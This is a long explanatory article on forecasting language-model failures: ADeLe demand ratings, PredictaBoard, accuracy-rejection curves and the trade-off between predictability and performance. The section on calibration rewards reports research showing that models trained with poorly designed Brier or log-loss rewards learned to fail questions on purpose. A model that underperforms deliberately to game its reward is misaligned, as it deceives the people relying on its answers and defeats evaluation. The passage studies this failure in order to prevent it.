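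Next, 15 language models answered all the questions. They ranged from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. The researchers then trained a separate random forest for each model, using only the 19 features as input.

### One question, step by step

One item in the collection is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it these demand levels:

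| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences (which include medicine) |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Understanding text, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Expressing ideas, limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | The other five scales |

The simplest way to forecast success is to compare these demands with the model's abilities. To measure a model's ability in natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand exceeds the one for natural sciences. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time, which is 4.3 for LLaMA-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study.

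An ability score is more stable than an average. LLaMA-3.1-405B got 62% of these science questions right. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a formula that combines the 18 comparisons into one forecast:

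$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's ability on scale $i$, $d_i$ is the question's demand, and $g$ is the chance of guessing the answer. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns each difference between ability and demand into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the two are equal. The exponent $r$ controls how strongly the lowest numbers pull down the result. The researchers tried three values of $r$, and 0.25 ranked questions best.

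Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has an ability of 4.3 on every scale and that nobody could guess the answer, so $g = 0$. The medical question's demand of 5 for applied sciences gives $\sigma(-0.7)$, or 0.33. The demand of 4 for natural sciences gives 0.57, and the other scales give between 0.79 and 0.99. With $r = 0.25$, the forecast is 0.68.

This is probably too optimistic. The formula is a kind of average, so 16 easy demands outweigh the hard one, even though good reading comprehension cannot make up for missing medical knowledge. The formula also fits poorly with the researchers' illustration of their method, in which they predict that a system will fail because one of its four abilities is too low. Over the whole collection, the formula has an average AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106.

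A random forest uses the model's record on earlier questions with similar demands to predict whether the model will answer the medical question correctly. It doesn't need the abilities or the formula, and it can learn that a demand level of 5 for applied sciences is often enough to cause failure, whatever the other levels are.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work directly from a question's text. One is a random forest that uses an average of numerical codes for the words as its input. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to predict success.

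The researchers ran three tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, the assessor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the researchers kept whole tasks out of the training data, and in the third, they kept out whole benchmarks. Related tasks can remain in the training data in the second test, which makes it easier than it may sound. For example, an assessor might face physics questions from a large exam collection after training on chemistry questions from the same collection.

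| Test | Demand levels: AUROC | Demand levels: calibration error | Fine-tuned LLaMA: AUROC | Fine-tuned LLaMA: calibration error | Word codes: AUROC | Word codes: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.805 | 0.032 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.692 | 0.121 | 0.480 | 0.114 |

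These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the demand levels and the fine-tuned model rank questions equally well. The demand levels do better when the questions are new, most clearly in calibration. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the fine-tuned model's probabilities are off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with less than 4 for the demand levels.

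The low calibration error on familiar tasks is less of an achievement, because in another experiment an assessor given only a single rating of overall difficulty had an even lower error of 0.001. Its AUROC was just 0.729.

The assessor based on word codes had an AUROC of 0.480 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. It had presumably learned which words were typical of easy and hard questions in its training benchmarks, and these clues misled it on others. The design of the test may also have lowered the score. If researchers remove an easy benchmark from the training data, the remaining questions are harder on average, so an assessor with no useful clues will underestimate success on the removed benchmark. If they remove a hard one, it will overestimate success.

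The averages also don't show that performance dropped more for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before it answers, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, and for the smaller o1-mini from 0.860 to 0.728. The researchers blame gaps in the range of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover and a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still solved many questions at level 5. They expect that a collection without such gaps would make forecasts as good for new benchmarks as for familiar ones, but they have not tested this. This matters because today's leading models also reason before answering.

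Training the demand-based assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning LLaMA for the same purpose took about 300 hours on a graphics chip. These times don't include rating the questions. The researchers need to rate their collection only once, but GPT-4o has to produce 18 ratings, each with written reasoning, for every new question. That could easily take more computation than letting a small model try the question. ADeLe is therefore not an obvious choice for saving computation, the aim of *Reject Before You Run*, unless the base system takes a great deal of computation to run or its mistakes do harm.

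### Recognising hard benchmarks

The assessor could reach an AUROC of 0.839 without being able to tell which of two similar questions the model will get right. In the earlier example of the quiz chatbot, each question's subject alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.81. ADeLe's questions are at least as varied, ranging from simple date arithmetic to Olympiad-level mathematics. An assessor could do well by rating Olympiad problems as hard, even if it could not predict which of them a model would solve.

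The natural check would be to compare assessors with a forecaster that knows only the model's success rate on each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues discuss a simple baseline that predicts the overall success rate for every question, so its AUROC is always 0.5. Calculating the assessors' AUROC separately for each benchmark would directly test whether they outperform the forecaster that knows only the benchmark success rates.

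Zhou and colleagues give indirect evidence in some of their other experiments. They trained versions of the assessor with fewer features and also tried a single rating, asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Features | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
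| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The figures are AUROCs. (The supplement seems to have swapped the captions for the last row's results on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, but the ADeLe scores quoted beside them show which is which.)

Atypicality, volume and unguessability largely reflect test design, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. An assessor with only these three features, and no information about the knowledge or reasoning a question requires, still reaches 0.742 on familiar tasks. The researchers conclude that such features account for much of the models' success on current benchmarks. An assessor with only the other 16 features does nearly as well as one with all 19, so the full assessor does not depend on these three. But the demands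 for knowledge and reasoning also differ between benchmarks, so this result does not show how well the assessor works within a single benchmark.

The full set of 19 features beats a single difficulty rating by 0.110 on familiar tasks but by only 0.048 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For two of the four DeepSeek models, the single rating ranked questions from unfamiliar benchmarks slightly better than the full set. The supplement calls ADeLe's lead over such alternatives large, which is fair for familiar tasks but overstated for new benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the full set is still clearly better calibrated, with an error of 0.037 against 0.090 for the single rating.

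Six features also predict almost as well as 19 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The most informative was how much a question requires the solver to know the limits of its own knowledge, followed by how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers argue against dropping the rest, because the most useful features differ between model families and could differ again for new benchmarks. The extra scales also help explain results, for instance by showing that larger models mainly gain knowledge, while models that reason before answering get better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

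A company with many kinds of work benefits from knowing which kinds a model can handle, even if the assessor cannot tell two similar cases apart. A hospital that uses a model only for dosage calculations needs an assessor that can. The Animal-AI study, whose tasks were all of one kind, is more relevant to the hospital. In that study, the task features improved the Brier score by only about an eighth.

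### Dependence on the annotator

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models that answered them, and it was the easiest model to predict. Its role as rater could explain this, since a model might rate a question as demanding because it would get the question wrong itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ratings with two other language models.

| Annotator | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
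|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

GPT-4o was still the most predictable model with either of the other annotators, so its double role as annotator and assessed model is unlikely to explain the result. The choice between two strong annotators hardly affects the AUROC. Using the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B as the annotator lowers the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, which may be acceptable to someone who cannot pay for 18 GPT-4o ratings per question.

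GPT-4o's third role was to help filter the questions, and its effect on the results is harder to dismiss. The researchers started with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter of them. They dropped questions that GPT-4o labelled highly subjective or ambiguous, those whose official answer it labelled surely wrong, and those where GPT-4o and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. This is sensible for measuring abilities, since a wrong official answer would count against a model that was right. But people do ask chatbots ambiguous questions, and in practice nobody can remove these before making a forecast, so the results are likely to be better than they would be for ordinary requests.

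Zhou and colleagues argue that their figures understate what the method can do, because mistakes in grading and rating add noise that no assessor could predict. Grading mistakes can explain only a little of the shortfall, since a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct. Mistakes in the ratings may matter more, as the weaker results with LLaMA-3.1-8B suggest.

Two other limits come from the scales. Two wordings of the same question will normally get the same levels, so the assessor cannot predict that a model will answer one correctly and not the other. The scales also stop at "5 or more", so they cannot separate the very hard questions that the strongest models get wrong from those they get right. The researchers propose a second set of guides, from 5 to 10 or more, for questions that reach the top of the first. That would require an annotator that can tell how hard such questions are,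 and the human raters already found some of the existing questions beyond their expertise.

### Shared assessors and later work

One argument for separate assessors is that they can learn from the records of many systems at once. Zhou and colleagues tried this by training a single assessor on the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra feature. It had 15 times as much data as an assessor for one model, but its AUROC was about the same as that assessor's on familiar tasks (0.838) and unfamiliar tasks (0.812), and slightly lower on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.735). Perhaps 16,108 results are enough for one model, in which case sharing records would help mainly when a model is new and has a short record. But an assessor can't relate a new model to the old ones from its name alone. The assessor in *Reject Before You Run* also received each model's number of parameters, which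 worked slightly better than the name when the researchers compared sets of features.

Other researchers have begun to use similar methods. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which is mainly about models' tendencies rather than their abilities, uses ADeLe's demand levels as features for assessors that estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, describes that extension as particularly exciting, but warns that a co-author's opinion of the method is likely to be biased.

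*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) uses grammatical and other linguistic features of prompts to predict how well language models perform in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a piece of software should do. A random forest explained about 40% of the variation in performance, while a single decision tree explained less than 15%. This supports ADeLe's general approach of describing the input and using a random forest to find the combinations of features that matter. The study does not test ADeLe itself, because it uses different features and predicts average scores rather than success on single questions.

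A stricter test of ADeLe would use questions and models that its designers did not choose, and report results both within and across benchmarks. The supplement mentions the PredictaBoard benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues as one possible setting for comparing ADeLe with rival assessors.

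## Should predictability come before performance?

In the agenda paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance, because trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on it. They illustrate each of the five with a self-driving car.

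Passengers who do not understand a self-driving car's software can still trust the car if they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. Without such signs, they may rely on it too much or too little. However, the definition of trust that Zhou and colleagues quote from European Union documents lists competence and reliability alongside predictability, so it gives no reason to rank one above the others.

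Liability for an accident depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and avoided it by deciding differently. Zhou and colleagues would judge foreseeability by whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. Under this test, a good assessor widens liability by making more accidents foreseeable. That would help victims claim compensation, but the public might prefer a car with fewer accidents, even if nobody can foresee them.

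The argument about control concerns human drivers who are supposed to take over in difficult conditions. If they can't tell in time when those conditions are coming, their presence gives a false sense of security and may make things worse.

In the paper's alignment example, a passenger asks a self-driving car for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner. That route is winding and has made the passenger sick before, so the car takes a gentler detour. Whether this is a good result depends on the passenger and the occasion, so a predictor needs information about both. The example is a reason to define validity carefully, but it does not show that predicting a valid result matters more than achieving one.

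The most direct argument for putting predictability before performance is safety. If the owner of a self-driving car can estimate the risk of each journey, they can refuse the dangerous ones, so the car doesn't have to be safe everywhere.

These arguments support the modest claim well. The ones about control and safety go further and suggest that some systems should not operate at all unless someone can predict their failures. But none of the five shows that better prediction matters more than better performance when a developer has to choose between them. That depends on how much harm an error does and what happens to the cases the system does not handle. The paper's discussion of trade-offs is more moderate than its abstract, and the goal it describes is useful systems together with good predictors.

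Making AI systems more predictable also carries risks. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that attackers could use forecasts of failure to find a system's weak points, and that people may rely too heavily on a system because it comes with an assessor. They expect the benefits to outweigh both risks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also argues for the strong claim, but starts from a principle used in aviation and nuclear power, that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably. It later qualifies the claim by adding that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The qualified claim is easier to defend because it makes the value of predictability depend on how the agent is used.

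### Systems that always fail, and systems that are simple

Predictability cannot be the only goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, with an unpredictability $\mathbb{Q}$ of zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest balancing $\mathbb{Q}$ against expected validity by looking for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

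A frontier narrows the range of systems to choose from, but people still have to choose among those that remain. It may even include a system that always fails, because no system can be more predictable. In the paper's comparison of two programs from the Animal-AI competition, Sparklemotion was more accurate and Juohmaru was more predictable. The paper says that a plot of both qualities could make Juohmaru preferable. But neither program beats the other on both measures, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for predictability.

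Keeping a system simple isn't enough to make its failures predictable either. The router that always picks the fourth department is very simple, but whether it is right still depends on the complaint. In general, if the base system has missed a pattern in its task, the assessor has to learn that pattern to predict the system's failures. A more sophisticated system may be easier to predict if it fails only on ambiguous complaints, because ambiguity can be easy to spot.

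### When is the less accurate system better?

Suppose a company can choose between two systems. System X gets 90% of cases right, and its errors are random. System Y gets only 60% right, but the company knows in advance which cases it will get wrong. A correct answer is worth 1 point, an error costs $c$ points, and leaving a case undone is worth 0. The company would use X on every case and Y only where it will succeed. The average values per case are

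$$\text{X: } 0.9 - 0.1c \qquad\qquad \text{Y: } 0.6$$

Y is better only when $c$ is greater than 3. X is worth 0.8 and is clearly better if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but it is worth only 0.4 if the penalty is 5 points.

This assumes that the cases Y can't handle go undone. If the company has a fallback worth $r$ points per case, Y's value rises to $0.6 + 0.4r$, and Y is better when

$$c > 3 - 4r$$

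For example, if the fallback is an employee who always finds the right answer but whose time is valued at half a point, then $r = 0.5$. Y is then better if an error loses more than 1 point. With a fallback worth more than 0.75, Y is better even if errors do no harm. The same employee doesn't help X unless the company hands over every case, because nobody knows which cases X will get wrong. But the fallback has to work on the cases that Y rejects, which may be hard for people too.

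The example only makes sense for tasks with many possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a company that knew which of Y's answers were wrong could reverse them and be right every time.

The result also depends heavily on X's accuracy. Without a fallback, the penalty per error at which X and Y break even is the difference in their accuracy divided by X's error rate. If X were 99% accurate, Y would be better only when the penalty exceeded 39 points. This partly supports an objection considered in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that sufficiently capable models make separate work on reliability unnecessary. The paper replies that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. A threshold of 39 points is low if an error means a fatal crash, but high for most office work.

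Finally, nobody has an assessor as good as Y's. Suppose a more realistic assessor accepts 90% of the cases that Y would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong. Y is then worth $0.54 - 0.04c$, and the break-even value of $c$ doubles to 6. That assessor would still have an AUROC of 0.90.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

People often can't put a number on how bad an error is, but they may know what error rate they can accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues based the main measures in PredictaBoard, their benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, on this idea. They also considered measures that weight outcomes by how bad they are, but these require a separate set of weights for each application.

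To draw an *accuracy-rejection curve*, the researchers rank all cases by their predicted chance of success. They then reject cases from the lowest-ranked up, calculating the model's accuracy on the remaining cases after each step. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and, by convention, ends at 100% when no cases remain. If the assessor is useful, accuracy rises as they reject more cases. In the data-wrangling study, the rule that raised GPT-3's accuracy from 55% to 69% by rejecting about a fifth of the cases corresponds to one point on such a curve.

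The *predictably valid region* is the share of cases the assessor can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. It is a practical counterpart of the validity envelope, but it uses the model's actual accuracy rather than the assessor's prediction.

System X's curve stays flat at 90%, while Y's rises from 60% to 100% once the company has rejected 40% of cases. If the company tolerates errors in 20% of the cases it accepts, X's region covers all cases and Y's covers 75%, which includes the 60% that Y gets right and another 15% that it gets wrong. With a limit of 5%, X's region is empty and Y's still covers about 63%. PredictaBoard also reports the area under the curve, which combines all possible limits into one number. The areas are almost equal, at 0.90 for X and about 0.91 for Y, so they are little help to a company that knows which errors it can tolerate.

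### What PredictaBoard found

The benchmark contains results for 41 language models, 38 from a public leaderboard and three versions of GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a collection of about 11,400 multiple-choice exam questions, and kept some of its questions for testing. They also tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains 5,761 questions of other kinds, mostly about reasoning.

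Each assessor used only the text of the question. The researchers tried four ways of turning text into numbers and three classifiers, two based on logistic regression and one on decision trees. Across 41 models, this made 492 pairs of model and assessor. Under the rules, an assessor cannot use the model's answer, so that the forecast comes before the answer and a persuasive answer cannot mislead the assessor. An assessor may use the model's internal activity, but none of these first assessors did.

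On new MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors did little better or worse than chance. Only a few did noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15 (always forecasting the model's average scores 0). No text representation was consistently best. Classifiers based on decision trees had lower Winkler scores than the others, which suggests they were poorly calibrated.

The best pairs had large predictably valid regions when the researchers required 80% accuracy. That threshold was not very demanding, since the best model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. At 90% the regions shrank sharply, and above 95% they almost disappeared for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the threshold, so no pair was best at all of them.

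Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, especially in calibration, and different pairs performed best. This test covers only the 38 leaderboard models, because the researchers had no GPT-4o results for it.

An assessor at this level would not make System Y worth choosing. Suppose it gives yes-or-no verdicts and accepts 70% of Y's successes and 30% of its errors, for an AUROC of 0.7. Y would be worth $0.42 - 0.12c$, which is less than X's value whatever the penalty $c$ for an error. An assessor that gives graded probabilities could accept only the safest cases, but the small regions at 90% accuracy suggest that it would accept few.

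The researchers also examined the GPT-4o results that its best assessor had rated least likely. The unexpected failures were mostly on short questions that seemed straightforward, while the unexpected successes were on long questions, many about law or engineering. The assessor had apparently learned to treat length and subject as signs of difficulty, which is sensible but misses whatever makes a short question hard.

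### Why ADeLe's figures are higher

ADeLe's assessors had an average AUROC of 0.839 on familiar tasks, far above PredictaBoard's best results. Little of this gap comes from ADeLe's scales for rating what each question demands. In the figures that Zhou and colleagues reproduce in the agenda paper, an assessor that uses only numerical representations of the words still reaches 0.805, and PredictaBoard's assessors used similar information.

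Differences between the language models do not explain it either. GPT-4o appears in both studies, and the assessor based on word codes reached 0.852 for it in ADeLe's collection. The same assessor reached 0.784 even for Babbage-002, which answers only 10% of the questions correctly.

The variety of ADeLe's questions is a more likely explanation, since an assessor can do well on them just by recognising questions from the easy benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, but its questions share one format and vary less in difficulty, so PredictaBoard is the better guide for a company whose cases are all similar.

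ADeLe's designers also removed ambiguous questions and questions with wrong official answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* shows that such cleaning can affect measured predictability. Its researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, because those tasks contained errors. Predictability then improved more noticeably than any other aspect of reliability, particularly in calibration. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

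### Is there a trade-off?

The strong claim matters only if developers have to give up some performance to gain predictability. PredictaBoard shows little sign of such a trade-off. At every required accuracy, the best pairs used models from the most accurate quarter. This is partly inevitable, because an accurate model needs fewer rejections to reach a given accuracy. But higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC, and high AUROCs also occurred only with accurate models.

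Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the weak models are inherently hard to predict, since richer descriptions of the questions made the assessors' Winkler scores worse for these models. This may be because the models guess. A model that picks at random from ten options will be right about 10% of the time, but nobody can predict on which questions. The unpredictability seems to depend on the test, however, as the result for Babbage-002 shows. In a varied collection of questions, an assessor can learn which ones are easy enough for a weak model to answer or guess.

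In PredictaBoard, the pattern reversed among the accurate models, and higher accuracy went with somewhat lower AUROC. Similarly, ADeLe's assessor had a slightly lower AUROC for OpenAI's o1 than for the less accurate GPT-4o, though o1 was still fairly easy to predict on familiar tasks.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' errors with human difficulty on Spelling Bee, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players form words from a few letters, using data from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku were also better at the puzzles, so better performance went with more human-like errors, although larger Qwen models were no more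 human-like than smaller ones. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newer models' stated confidence was noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Higher accuracy therefore did not consistently improve or reduce predictability.

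The models in all these comparisons also differ in size, training data and much else. To find out how much aiming for predictability reduces performance, researchers have to train the same model with and without that aim.

### Giving up accuracy for a better partnership

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) did this with small classifiers that advise a person. The person accepts a recommendation if the classifier is confident enough and otherwise solves the case alone. The payoffs resemble those in the example of X and Y. In the main experiments, a correct decision earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point. A person who solves a case alone is always right but loses half a point for the effort, and should therefore accept a recommendation only if the classifier is at least 75% confident.

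The researchers first trained each classifier for accuracy, then retrained it to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions. They reasoned that accuracy matters only where the person relies on the classifier, so a simple classifier might help the team more by sacrificing accuracy on the uncertain cases. The table shows the effect of retraining on simple linear classifiers for four real datasets. The researchers calculated the expected value from the classifier's own probabilities, and the achieved value from whether the decisions were right.

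| Prediction task | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in expected value | Change in achieved value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Credit risk (German data) | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Death in hospital | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

Accuracy fell on all four datasets, and so did the value the team achieved. On the FICO data, the retrained classifier lost a third of its accuracy, was always uncertain, and left every case to the person. The expected value rose to 0.5 points, which is what the person would achieve alone.

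The method did work on an artificial dataset that the researchers designed to show the effect. The linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, but the achieved value rose from 0.593 to 0.654. A less accurate system can therefore be more useful to the people who work with it, particularly if it is too simple to be right in every case. The results on real datasets do not show that developers can obtain this benefit in practice.

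### Training models to know when they are right

More recent experiments with language models suggest that one form of predictability costs very little. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with its answer. In ordinary training of this kind, a model receives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has nothing to lose by guessing. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty. If $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

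$$R = o - (q-o)^2$$

It might seem that a model could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. The researchers prove that it cannot. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and it states this honestly, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then get $-0.21$ for an honest attempt, but 0 for failing on purpose and saying so. Training for calibration alone can therefore produce a system that always fails.

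The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
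| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tasks: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Other tasks: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on HotpotQA and gained slightly on the other tasks. Its confidence, which had been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, became moderately informative. A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other tasks. In this experiment, the model's own confidence estimates transferred better than the classifier did.

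In an experiment on mathematics, one variant was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on tasks outside mathematics did drop significantly. For this variant, the researchers showed the model written analyses of uncertainty for 500 solutions before training it with the new reward. They suspect that this extra step made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

The size of the penalty also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied which rewards encourage deliberate errors. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. The model then earns more by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with badly designed rewards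 began to do this selectively on real datasets, while well-designed rewards prevented it. Rewards based on the log-loss have the same fault, because its penalties have no upper limit.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the penalty for errors. In a quiz where a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. If an error loses 3 points, $t$ is 75%. The reward that Damani and colleagues used is equivalent to an average over many such quizzes with different penalties, in which the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$. The training therefore doesn't assume a single penalty, and each user can choose a threshold afterwards.

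*RL-ARC* (2026) also aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy. It adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer.

These methods make a model better at reporting its errors, which is not quite the agenda's goal. The model outputs its confidence only after it has reasoned and answered, so the forecast is reactive. Users and outside assessors may also find the errors as hard to foresee as before.

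### Changing the errors themselves

Zhou and colleagues propose methods that would change which errors a model makes. One would penalise errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones during training, so that the model fails mainly where people expect it to. This could help create a range of difficulty in which the model makes no errors, which even GPT-4 lacked on most kinds of question in the reliability study. The penalty could also lower average accuracy, if the model gets better at easy tasks but worse at hard ones. Many users would still be better off, because they would know which answers to check.

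A second proposal is to use human expectations to teach models to abstain from tasks beyond their abilities. This would bring back some of the avoidant answers that developers have largely trained out of their models. As the example of X and Y shows, abstaining is worthwhile if errors do enough harm or if someone else can take over the case.

The agenda paper also mentions research in which neural networks learned to predict their own internal states as an extra task. The networks became simpler and used their parameters more efficiently, which Zhou and colleagues think may make them more predictable. Their warning about simple systems applies here, since a simpler network's errors are not necessarily easier to foresee.

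The paper's most direct suggestion is to use interpretability methods to alter a model's internal representations so that a particular assessor can predict it better. The developer would also have to reward correct answers, because the easiest change would be to make the model fail wherever the assessor predicts failure. The paper presents all four ideas as promising directions and does not measure how much any of them would reduce accuracy.

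## Do predictions hold for new benchmarks, agents and future models?

Assessors learn from past results, so they have the least relevant data when a company switches to a new model, gives its model an unfamiliar kind of work, or plans around a model that nobody has trained yet. Forecasts are also most useful in these cases, because the company has little experience of its own to rely on.

### A new model

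AI companies replace their models often, and an assessor trained on one model's record may not suit the next. To avoid collecting thousands of new results each time, *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) proposes testing the new model on about 100 reference questions that older models have already answered. The pattern of right and wrong answers serves as a description of the model, in place of details such as its size and training data, which companies often keep secret. A *generic assessor*, trained on the older models' full records, uses this description and a numerical representation of a new question to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

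The researchers tried this on two collections of questions. The first, KindsOfReasoning, has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, with results for 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on results from models up to GPT-3.5 and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. The second has 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a public benchmark, and the new models were Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

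The generic assessor ranked new questions from familiar datasets only slightly worse than assessors trained on each new model's own results. It needed a new model's results on just 100 questions, compared with about 26,000 for the assessor trained on GPT-4's results, a reduction of more than 99%. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as choosing them with clustering or factor analysis.

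Predictions were much worse when the training data excluded whole kinds of question, such as causal reasoning or law. On some of these tests, even the assessors with the new model's full record did poorly. Simpler forecasters that ignored either the new model's results or the older models' results sometimes beat the generic assessor. When arithmetic was held out, a version of it that used random reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4, so it tended to rank failures above successes.

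Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that language models are inherently hard to predict, though they acknowledge that better descriptions of the questions might help. This possibility deserves more weight because all their assessors relied on similar representations of the text. Predictions based on ADeLe's ratings of what a question demands later reached an average AUROC of 0.747 on unfamiliar benchmarks, though with different models and questions.

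Other methods predict only a new model's average score on a benchmark, so that the whole benchmark doesn't have to be run. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 of them on 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each. In the main tests, the methods had access to a new model's results on only 50 questions, along with older models' results on every question. The simplest method averages the 50 results. The others try to improve on that average by using the older models' results.

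The researchers first picked the "new" models at random. Then they made the test more realistic by treating the weakest half of the models as old and the strongest 30% as new. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | 50 questions, similar new models | 50 questions, stronger new models | 200 questions, stronger new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
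| Regression on the sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, based on the theory of educational tests | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW, a correction to the sample average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

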